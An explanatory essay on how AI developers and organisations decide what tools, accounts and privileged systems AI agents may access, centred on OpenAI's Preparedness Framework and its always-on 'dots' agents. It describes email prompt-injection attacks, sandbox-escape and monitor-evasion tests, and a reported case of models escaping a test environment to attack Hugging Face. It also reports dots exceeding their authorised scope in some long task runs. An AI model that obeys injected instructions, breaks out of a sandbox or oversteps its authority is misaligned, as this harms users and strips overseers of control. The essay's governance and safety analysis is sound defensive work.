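# Pre-Deployment Decisions on AI Access to Tools, Networks and Privileged Systems

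## What it means to clear an AI system for access

An AI model by itself produces output, usually text. The effects this output can have depend on what people connect the model to, such as a web browser, a machine for running code, an email account or a payment system. Somebody has to decide on each connection before the system goes into use, even if the model is good or well-behaved. AI companies make these decisions when they add features, and the organisations that buy AI systems make them again for their own staff and data. Governments constrain these decisions by law.

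For example, an AI assistant that can only write text can draft an email reply if the user pastes in the message. The user then corrects the draft and decides whether to send it. The same assistant could be given access to read the mailbox, and later to send email as well. The AI company Anthropic made the last of these changes to its assistant, Claude. Earlier Anthropic documentation described Claude's Gmail connector, the add-on that links it to Google's mail service, as read-only. On 19 August, Android Authority (2026) reported that Claude could now write and send replies. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show no new model between 24 July and 1 September, so the new ability came from the connector.

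Giving an AI assistant access to email changes the harm it can do. A text-only assistant does damage when a person believes or uses a bad answer. Once it can read mail, the model's input includes private correspondence and anything a stranger sends the user. This allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the system will read. If the assistant can also send mail, a stranger's message might get it to forward a contract or a password-reset link. It can also do harm without an attacker, such as by sending a customer a mistaken promise under the user's name. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *PACE* that injected text can have real effects when a system can send mail, write files or spend money.

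### Models, systems and tools

Regulators and researchers have used the terms "AI system" and "AI model" loosely. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure those numbers fit into), while a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission explains that a model becomes a system only when something more is added, such as a user interface.

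The list of components has to be longer for decisions about access. An AI system is a model together with its tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. A tool is a function through which the model reads from or acts on something outside itself. "Email access" covers several tools. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists separate tools for searching threads, creating drafts, forwarding, sending, and creating filters, which are standing rules for incoming mail that keep working after the conversation has ended. Enterprise administrators can grant or withhold connector tools one by one, so a company can permit searching without permitting sending.

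An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually through tools. EU law does not define the term, but the European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

Privileged channels are routes that carry authority ordinary users lack, such as administrator credentials, payment rights or write access to live systems. The account that can reset every employee's password is a privileged channel, unlike an employee's own mailbox. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. When Anthropic launched Cowork, its version of Claude for office tasks, in January 2026, the program ran on the user's computer inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, with access to local files. A sandbox does not contain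 what a program does through tools that reach outside it. A message sent with an email tool, for example, leaves the sandbox however well the sandbox confines everything else.

### Who may use it, what it may say, what it may reach

Debates about AI access often mix three separate questions: who may use the model, what it may say, and which tools, networks and systems it may reach. A company answers the first when it reserves its strongest model for a few departments, for example, and refusals to explain how to build a weapon fall under the second. Content rules don't stop a model with email access from sending a polite, accurate message to the wrong recipient. A model with hardly any content rules can affect only its user if it runs in a sandbox with no network connection.

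The question of who may use a system has the longest history. OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of its language model GPT-2, believing them less open to misuse. It kept the successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and let approved users query it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software call the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned the GPT-3 arrangement into a general principle that developers should offer controlled interaction with a model without handing over the model itself.

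Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. A developer who hands over the file cannot take it back, and cannot stop the recipient from copying it or training the safety features out of it. Releasing only part of the information doesn't help much, because any amount that is enough for good uses is also enough for bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer who keeps the model on a server and lets people use it there has finer control. The developer can set *use controls*, which limit who uses the model and for what, and *modification and reproduction controls*, which keep users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the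 use controls. The developer can also monitor how people use the model and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

An obvious objection is that this lets AI companies, which have products to sell, decide who gets access to what. Shevlane takes the concern seriously and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. Shevlane also argues that open release gives each user freedom but no say over how others use the technology. The point about open release is fair, but developers remain in charge until an outside body sets those standards.

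Shevlane uses "access" to mean a user's access to a model. The email assistant also needs access to the user's accounts, which hardly mattered for a model that only returned text. Much of safety policy also developed around the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term *model-level governance* in *Position* for measures that depend on a model's capability profile. A developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, then chooses security measures and safeguards to match. This works best while a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it.

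Goemans and colleagues argue that the condition is weakening because builders can get more out of an unchanged model by adding tools, elaborate prompts or teams of cooperating agents. They call this effect *systems gain*. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. No developer can try every combination before release. One objection is that the impressive demonstrations mostly used models at or near the frontier, so the model still matters most. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model matters and want to supplement model-level governance with rules for systems, for the organisations behind them, for agents and for cloud services.

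They also think that standard tool use doesn't change the safety assessment of the base model. This is probably right if the question is whether a system has dangerous abilities that its model lacked, since an email tool would add little. But the tool lets a system do damage with quite ordinary abilities. A capability test on the model will not detect that risk, so access needs its own review. Agent governance, as Goemans and colleagues call it, comes closer to addressing the problem because it includes limits on what an agent may access and where it may operate.

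### One email, two kinds of decision

An *admission decision* determines, before a system runs, whether it may have a given kind of access and on what conditions. *Runtime authorisation* checks, while the system is running, whether a particular action may go ahead. To send an email, for example, a system needs both prior approval to use email and authorisation to send that particular message.

At a company with a Team plan for Claude, an owner of the company's Claude account must first enable the Gmail connector, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. If the company's Google settings block outside apps, its Google administrator must also mark Claude as trusted. An employee then signs in to Google and accepts a permissions screen that mentions sending email. All of these steps are part of admission and happen before any message exists.

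Some days later a customer writes to ask about a refund, and the employee tells Claude to answer. Claude reads the thread and drafts a reply, then stops because by default it needs approval before it sends anything. The employee checks the address and wording and approves, a step called runtime authorisation. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes the same step in OpenAI's assistant. The user opened the exact message, read it and clicked "Allow", and the email arrived seconds later.

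The approval step is optional, however. In *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, Schoon describes the setting that removes it. On company plans, the owners decide whether members may use that setting. This is an admission decision about whether a runtime check will exist, and the owners make it once for all later messages.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives runtime authorisation a formal shape:

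authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

Here T is the proposed tool call with its details, P a "passport" recording the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and Π the set of rules in force. The result is a decision D (allow, deny or escalate) and a signed log entry L. The same inputs must always give the same decision, no AI model may be involved in making it, and an expired passport or missing rules must lead to a denial. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) defines more outcomes, including a request for more evidence and, where control over the agent is only partial, just recording the action. Only T is new at the moment of action, so the admission decision is made earlier, when someone writes P and Π.

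The software company GitLab combines both stages in one product. An agent is first admitted to a project. Then, under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, each tool is set to run freely, run only with the user's approval, or stay blocked. By default, the agent can read freely but must ask before it writes or deletes.

Even a thorough initial review often can't replace later checks. Li and colleagues show why with a hypothetical mail add-on whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. A written description tells the model how to compose that text. The harmless version prescribes a fixed template and the malicious version tells the model to copy in a credential, but the code and interface are identical. A reviewer whose evidence cannot distinguish the two must give both the same verdict, and since one of them leaks the credential, the only safe verdict is to keep checking what goes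 out. The theorem does not apply to a reviewer who has evidence that distinguishes the versions. Even so, some evidence is unavailable at the initial review, because the actual text of the message, what the agent has read so far and what the user asked for come together only just before the tool runs.

Runtime checks can also come too late. When Claude retrieves mail, Anthropic stores it on its servers along with the chat, so the mail has already left a firm's systems by the time an employee approves a reply. If the firm must keep client correspondence on its own systems, it has to decide whether it can allow this before anyone connects a mailbox.

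This field has no agreed name. "Admissibility" is not an established term, and the few writers who use it mostly mean a later check, made after deployment. Ciappa coined "architectural admissibility" in *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance*, a self-published essay of January 2026. It means a test, before execution, of whether a system may act at all, however sound its reasoning. The essay compares this to aviation, where a pilot's skill does not replace clearance for take-off. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) applies the word to the moment of action and requires the check and the action to form one indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them. *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026) requires an "allow" from an authority outside the executing system before any action begins. The text is an internet draft,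 a working document that one independent researcher submitted in May, and it has no official status as a standard.

The earlier sense does appear in robotics. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a robot should admit a new version of a skill, as well as whether it may perform a given action. In their simulations, swapping in new versions without review gave 72.9% task success, but the rate of unsafe activations rose to 60% by the sixth round of upgrades. Staged review reduced that rate to zero, with a modest drop in task success to 67.4%. These were simulated manipulation tasks, which are very different from office software. AI companies generally speak of "deployment decisions", a broader phrase that also covers releasing a model with no tools.

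### Who has to say yes

The developer decides which tools exist and which are on by default, sometimes under a formal policy such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A government can set conditions on a kind of system or ban it. The deploying organisation, the company or public body that uses the system, decides which of the available tools its people may connect and to what data.

Governments have blocked finished AI services. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues see a gap in this approach because the restriction applied to the service, while the data may have remained embedded in the model.

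A single feature can need several approvals, even inside one company. For ChatGPT to act in a company's Gmail accounts, OpenAI must offer the action and the administrator of the ChatGPT workspace must leave it enabled. The Google administrator must also approve the matching "scope", a specific permission that Google grants to an outside app. The user must then connect the account, and gets an error if the scope is missing. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 gained the ability to send mail in July 2026, but this also needs approval on both sides. An administrator must consent to the wider permissions on Microsoft's side, and a separate approval must enable the tools in Claude.

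No regulator takes part in that chain for an ordinary inbox. When the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. If the same send tool were part of a system that screens job applicants and emails the rejections, the system would probably count as high-risk, because employment is one of the Act's sensitive areas. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider would have to meet requirements on risk management, logging and human oversight before putting the system on the EU market. The employer's administrators would still have to switch the tool on.

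## Inside the developer: which changes are reviewed and who decides

An administrator can only switch on a tool that the developer has chosen to offer. For the riskiest of these choices, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must review, who advises and who decides.

The framework covers only severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, this means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The harms an email tool might cause, such as a leaked contract or a stolen password, fall far below that threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety work also addresses smaller harms, but the framework's reports, advisers and named decision-maker are involved only where severe harm is a real possibility, so many new forms of access will never go through them.

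### What triggers a review

OpenAI tracks three areas of ability under the framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area it sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", which are levels of dangerous ability that require specified safeguards. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical model opens a route with no precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if, with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

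The framework covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if it could plausibly reach one of these thresholds, unless an existing Safeguards Report (OpenAI's internal account of the protections around a deployment) already deals with the risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use
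- any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply (OpenAI mentions fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights and "significant new features")
- small updates, or smaller models distilled from larger ones, that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

The example of internal agents extends the framework to internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. A coding agent with access to OpenAI's servers may need a review even if no customer will ever use it. This makes sense because an agent inside the company can be much closer to the model's weights and the company's credentials than a customer's agent is. But the example covers only agents that advance the frontier of capability. Giving an older, weaker agent administrator credentials for the first time would require a review only if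 it qualified as a significant change to an existing deployment.

Most decisions about access would count, if at all, as new features on an existing model. If OpenAI let a small model, far below the High level in every area, send email and spend money, the framework would not apply, whatever damage the model might do with those tools, because the model has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The framework would apply if OpenAI gave internet access to a model that is already High in cybersecurity and whose Safeguards Report assumes it runs in a sandbox with no connection, because that assumption would no longer hold.

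Cases like the sandboxed model could come up often. OpenAI lists limits on internet access, tools, credentials and files among the protections that can show a misaligned model cannot cause severe harm. If a Safeguards Report relies on one of these limits, lifting it removes part of the argument for the original release. A reviewer could check this fairly mechanically by comparing each proposed feature with the limits the report relies on.

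The thresholds also cover what a model can do with tools. One way a model can count as Critical in biology is by completing the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to tools and equipment. OpenAI therefore tests models with the best available scaffolds, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools. It treats any single round of tests as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. This partly addresses the concern of Goemans and colleagues that builders can add abilities after the developer has finished testing.

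When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the decision falls to the Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI staff who review safety evidence and recommend whether to deploy. But nobody is assigned under the framework to bring these cases to the group, so a product team that considers its new connector minor could launch it without consulting them. Any employee can raise concerns about a possible violation, but only those who have noticed the launch and thought about its risks will do so.

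### The version in force

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, according to its update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). In version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year.

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 framework (version 2), as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two developments that had raised the company's concern: its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. When OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. No successor seems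 to have appeared by early December, so version 2 is still in force. It now has a companion, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements and does not replace it.

The late rewrite left a gap in the rules. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't define that standard because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that Astra reached it before the update. The campaign acknowledges that OpenAI paused some training and testing and announced stronger protections, but argues that the company improvised them. Improvised protections can still be good, but the people who judged whether these were sufficient had no published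 standard to use, and outsiders don't have one either.

### Dots: new access for an existing model

Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, are a useful test of the trigger for review because OpenAI changed what the model could access without changing the model. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. On 29 September it launched dots, which run on the same model, and described them in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and uses whatever tools the user connects. It handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often passes parts of a job to other agents.

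OpenAI does not say which part of the framework's scope covers dots. They fit best as a significant new feature on an existing model. They are not a new frontier model, and although they might count as an agentic system that advances the frontier, OpenAI describes them as built on existing model and agent capabilities.

OpenAI drew heavily on its review of Astra. It carried over Astra's ratings, High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, and referred readers to the main card for the evidence. The new tests mainly covered what might go wrong when an agent works for long periods, on its own initiative, with access to someone's accounts.

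In one email test, each simulated dot received 500 messages, 166 of them attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The attacks tried to make the dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails sent over 100 runs succeeded. In another version, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email based on the dot's responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed. Even if those attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as high as about 1 in 900. They were not independent, and they all came from one automated attacker, so a skilled human might do better.

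Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policy, which sets when a dot must ask first, and the changes reduced the problems in the scenarios it tested.

The most concerning result came from a test of long task sequences. A dot received a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one. The limits of its authority often changed along the way without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer them from business records and context. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for going beyond the authorised scope when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, and typical ones were carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document. But an always-on agent will go through far more than a dozen tasks, and the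 test doesn't show whether the rate levels off. When someone changed their permissions explicitly, dots passed all 17 cases.

OpenAI also tested the runtime authorisation that dots would depend on. A second model, called Auto-review, checks certain commands and can block them before they run. For the test, OpenAI edited records of dots that its employees were using so that an action became forbidden, for example by deleting the part of a message in which the user had allowed it. Auto-review generally performed well, though somewhat less so where the user's authorisation was ambiguous. The records show that dots were already in internal use before the launch, but the appendix reports the decision on the public launch.

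OpenAI was fairly open about why it launched with some known vulnerabilities. It judged the launch appropriate because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. OpenAI therefore accepted residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

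Access did get its own review in this case, but the framework may not have guaranteed one. Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity, so almost any large change to its deployment could qualify for review. The same features on a much weaker model might not have qualified. Diverted payments and forwarded mail fall far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI tested for more than the framework required and could test for less next time without breaking it.

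OpenAI first offered dots on its more expensive plans, then opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. This is staged access, in which a developer opens a feature to selected users first and more widely later. The framework's examples of changed deployment conditions don't include an increase in users. Adding users gives attackers many more inboxes to try, even though it doesn't make the agent more capable.

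### Who recommends and who decides

Once the framework applies, staff run a set of automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, staff write the Safeguards Report, which matches each path to severe harm with the protections against it. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions.

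If the group thinks a deployment is too dangerous, its job is to suggest what would make it acceptable. Rejecting the deployment outright is not on this list, and OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This approach is quite sensible for decisions about access, because access is easy to divide into smaller pieces. For instance, the group could recommend that an agent be allowed to draft emails but not send them, or to browse the web but not buy anything.

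Much of this review can be quick because OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards it has already tested. When OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card on 22 September, the group concluded that both were below Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI applied the same safeguards as for their predecessors.

The group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the residual risk.

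The person in the leadership role also has a great deal of control over the advisers, whom OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as internal safety leaders from across the company. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs to make, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. The appendix also rules out a "filibuster" by letting leadership decide without the group's participation, so the group can't hold up a launch by failing to reach a view.

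The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It can review decisions and demand reports and information from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The table compares these written rules with what OpenAI has published about dots.

| | Written rule (version 2) | Dots, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, with risks that no existing Safeguards Report addresses | Not stated; a significant new feature on an existing model fits best |
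| Adviser | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Final decider | Chief executive or designee | "OpenAI leadership", with no individual named |
| Board role | May review and reverse | None mentioned |
| Separate review of tool access? | Only if the change itself meets the trigger | Yes, with new tests and a Safeguards Report, but with the model's existing capability ratings |

OpenAI may also relax its requirements in an area where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it.

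Other developers have policies of the same general kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that these policies share features including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and some form of internal and external oversight. METR also stresses that each policy takes its own approach. OpenAI writes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that its criteria for which abilities to track draw partly on Meta's.

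### Advisers chosen by the decider

A chief executive who picks the advisers, can drop them after a year and may decide without them is unlikely to meet much resistance, even if everyone acts in good faith. A member who has objected to two launches will wonder whether to object to a third, and a chief executive under commercial pressure may come to prefer members who find ways to launch. Leadership can also reject a recommendation, and the public might not find out. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing its reasons for a major deployment, but not the group's advice. For dots, OpenAI disclosed that the group had made a recommendation but did not publish the text.

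There is still a case for this arrangement. A single decider is easier to hold to account than a committee with the power to block a launch, whose members would share responsibility for a bad decision. A single decider can also act quickly when a risk appears suddenly, and the framework has a fast track for such cases. The group's views should also be on record, since OpenAI undertakes to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, subject to limits on sensitive material. Most importantly, the board can overrule the chief executive.

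This defence depends mostly on the board, since knowing whom to blame helps little if nobody can act on it. The board's powers have grown since OpenAI wrote version 2. In October 2025 the company finished restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, overseen by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing it. According to Not For Private Gain, the Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release. The concessions also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security.

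The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. He also said it had met no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, although the public doesn't know which models were involved, or whether the committee was worried about what they could do or what they could access.

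Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do this reliably. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second such director within a year of the restructuring but had not yet named one. All but one of the people who can overrule the company's leadership are therefore the company's own directors. The two delays suggest they may still be willing to say no, but they are less independent of the company than the structure implies.

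It is also unclear which decisions about access need the committee's approval. Its right of approval covers actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how it interprets this phrase. A new frontier model surely counts, but letting an existing model work in people's inboxes around the clock might not. If the committee reviews only new models, the chief executive and their chosen advisers decide on launches like that of dots.

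### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group and the board depend on the staff who run the tests and write the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and later added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

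In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI says one executive does.

For access reviews, the division by subject matters more than the name. An agent that reads mail and makes payments doesn't fit under biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, though it may touch on cybersecurity. With this division, someone still has to be responsible for the risks that come from permissions and connected accounts. The tests for dots show that OpenAI had people working on those risks in September, after the reported change.

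OpenAI was also losing experienced people. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, among that summer's departures. Staff turnover can affect how well advisers know the systems and how confidently they object, even though it doesn't change who has the authority to decide.

### Assessors from outside

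Outsiders might be freer to object than insiders who depend on the company for their positions. Until recently, though, outsiders usually saw only the final model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, and too narrow, because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. For example, a tester who receives only a finished model doesn't learn which credentials the company's own agents hold.

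METR had already tried a broader approach early in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, in which it could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

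Anthropic then pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced such access for six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Anthropic's pledge with a similar one on 12 September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced more modest agreements, under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

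Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, in training, in evaluations and in internal deployment. Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell a clean result from one where the assessors weren't allowed to look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

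NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge but welcomed it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had acted voluntarily. Both judgements seem right, since an assessor with a fixed scope can do useful work within it but, unlike an employee, can't follow up on something worrying outside it.

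Neither company has described its assessors as having a say over releases. The assessors investigate and publish, and the chief executive or whoever else holds the authority decides. Publication can put pressure on that person, but usually after the decision. The OpenAI pilots also don't cover every new product. For a launch like that of dots, the framework provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available. The Safety Advisory Group may ask for an independent opinion but doesn't have to.

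## The evidence for granting access and the conditions attached

When OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model, its main evidence is in the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report.

### What the model could do

For the Capabilities Report, staff test a model under conditions that favour an attacker. They use the best available tools, the model's highest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, it would also test fine-tuned versions, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model themselves.

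OpenAI calls its automated tests scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a High or Critical level. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research, such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. The group also considers how sound the tests are, so a score doesn't settle the rating by itself.

A test result can depend on how staff count refusals. One biology test for GPT-6 Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI relied on the higher figure, which was the cautious choice because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and somebody may find a way around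 the refusal.

### What would stop it

After staff match safeguards to each route to severe harm, they decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. The finished Safeguards Report also contains the results, an estimate of the residual risk and any notable gaps in the evidence.

Staff considered three catastrophic cybersecurity scenarios for Astra: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. They assessed how much expertise, time and money Astra would save an attacker in each. They also considered attacks Astra might start without being asked, such as one on someone else's live system.

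If the Safety Advisory Group is not ready to recommend deploying an agent that makes payments, it might ask for further tests, such as more attempts to trick the agent into paying a fraudster. It might also propose different conditions, such as a spending limit.

The group must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for that judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Staff do set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the public sees only a summary of the Safeguards Report because the full text could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore see many of the test scores and the final decision, but not the pass marks.

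### Eight claims about safety

OpenAI's framework lists eight kinds of claim that a Safeguards Report can include. Three concern people misusing a model, and five concern a misaligned model causing harm by itself.

| Threat | Claim | What the developer has to show | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness | Users can't get harmful help, even with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) | Automated and expert attacks, public bounties |
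| Malicious user | Usage monitoring | Monitors catch misuse before the harm grows too large | Detection rates, speed of response |
| Malicious user | Trust-based access | The people with access won't use it to cause the harm | Careful monitoring as access widens |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long, independent tasks |
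| Misaligned model | Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations, even without instructions | Adversarial scenarios, records of past use |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Large-scale realistic tests |
| Misaligned model | System oversight | People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | Attempts to get past the monitors |
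| Misaligned model | System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need | Attacks on the sandbox and permissions |

The system architecture claim is the one about access. OpenAI includes in it limits on internet access, tools, credentials, files and persistence, which is the ability to keep information or continue running over time. A bookkeeping agent that can read invoices but has no bank credentials cannot pay a fraudster, even if it mistakes a forged invoice for a real one.

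This claim is attractive because an engineer can check a list of permissions without having to establish what the model values or how it would behave in a strange situation. But the claim holds only if the model can't get around its limits, so OpenAI proposes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past weaker copies of the real security controls. If the model can't defeat the weaker copies, the real controls will probably hold, and if it starts to defeat them, the company has an early warning.

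Sandbox Bench, a test with a similar purpose, has 22 challenges that OpenAI modelled on the kinds of software in its internal systems, including programs that run code and programs that control what leaves a network. Astra broke 10, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs alone, because further layers surround them. Still, an argument that isolation was adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol would need new evidence for Astra, even if both models had the same permissions.

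Each new tool also weakens the claim. An agent that browses, runs code and uses people's accounts already has much of the access it is claimed to lack, and dots have persistence too, because they keep running between tasks. For Astra's public release, OpenAI called the model's alignment its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treated monitoring as an extra layer. Limits on access mattered more while Astra was still inside the company.

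### Astra's rating, from 7 August to 1 September

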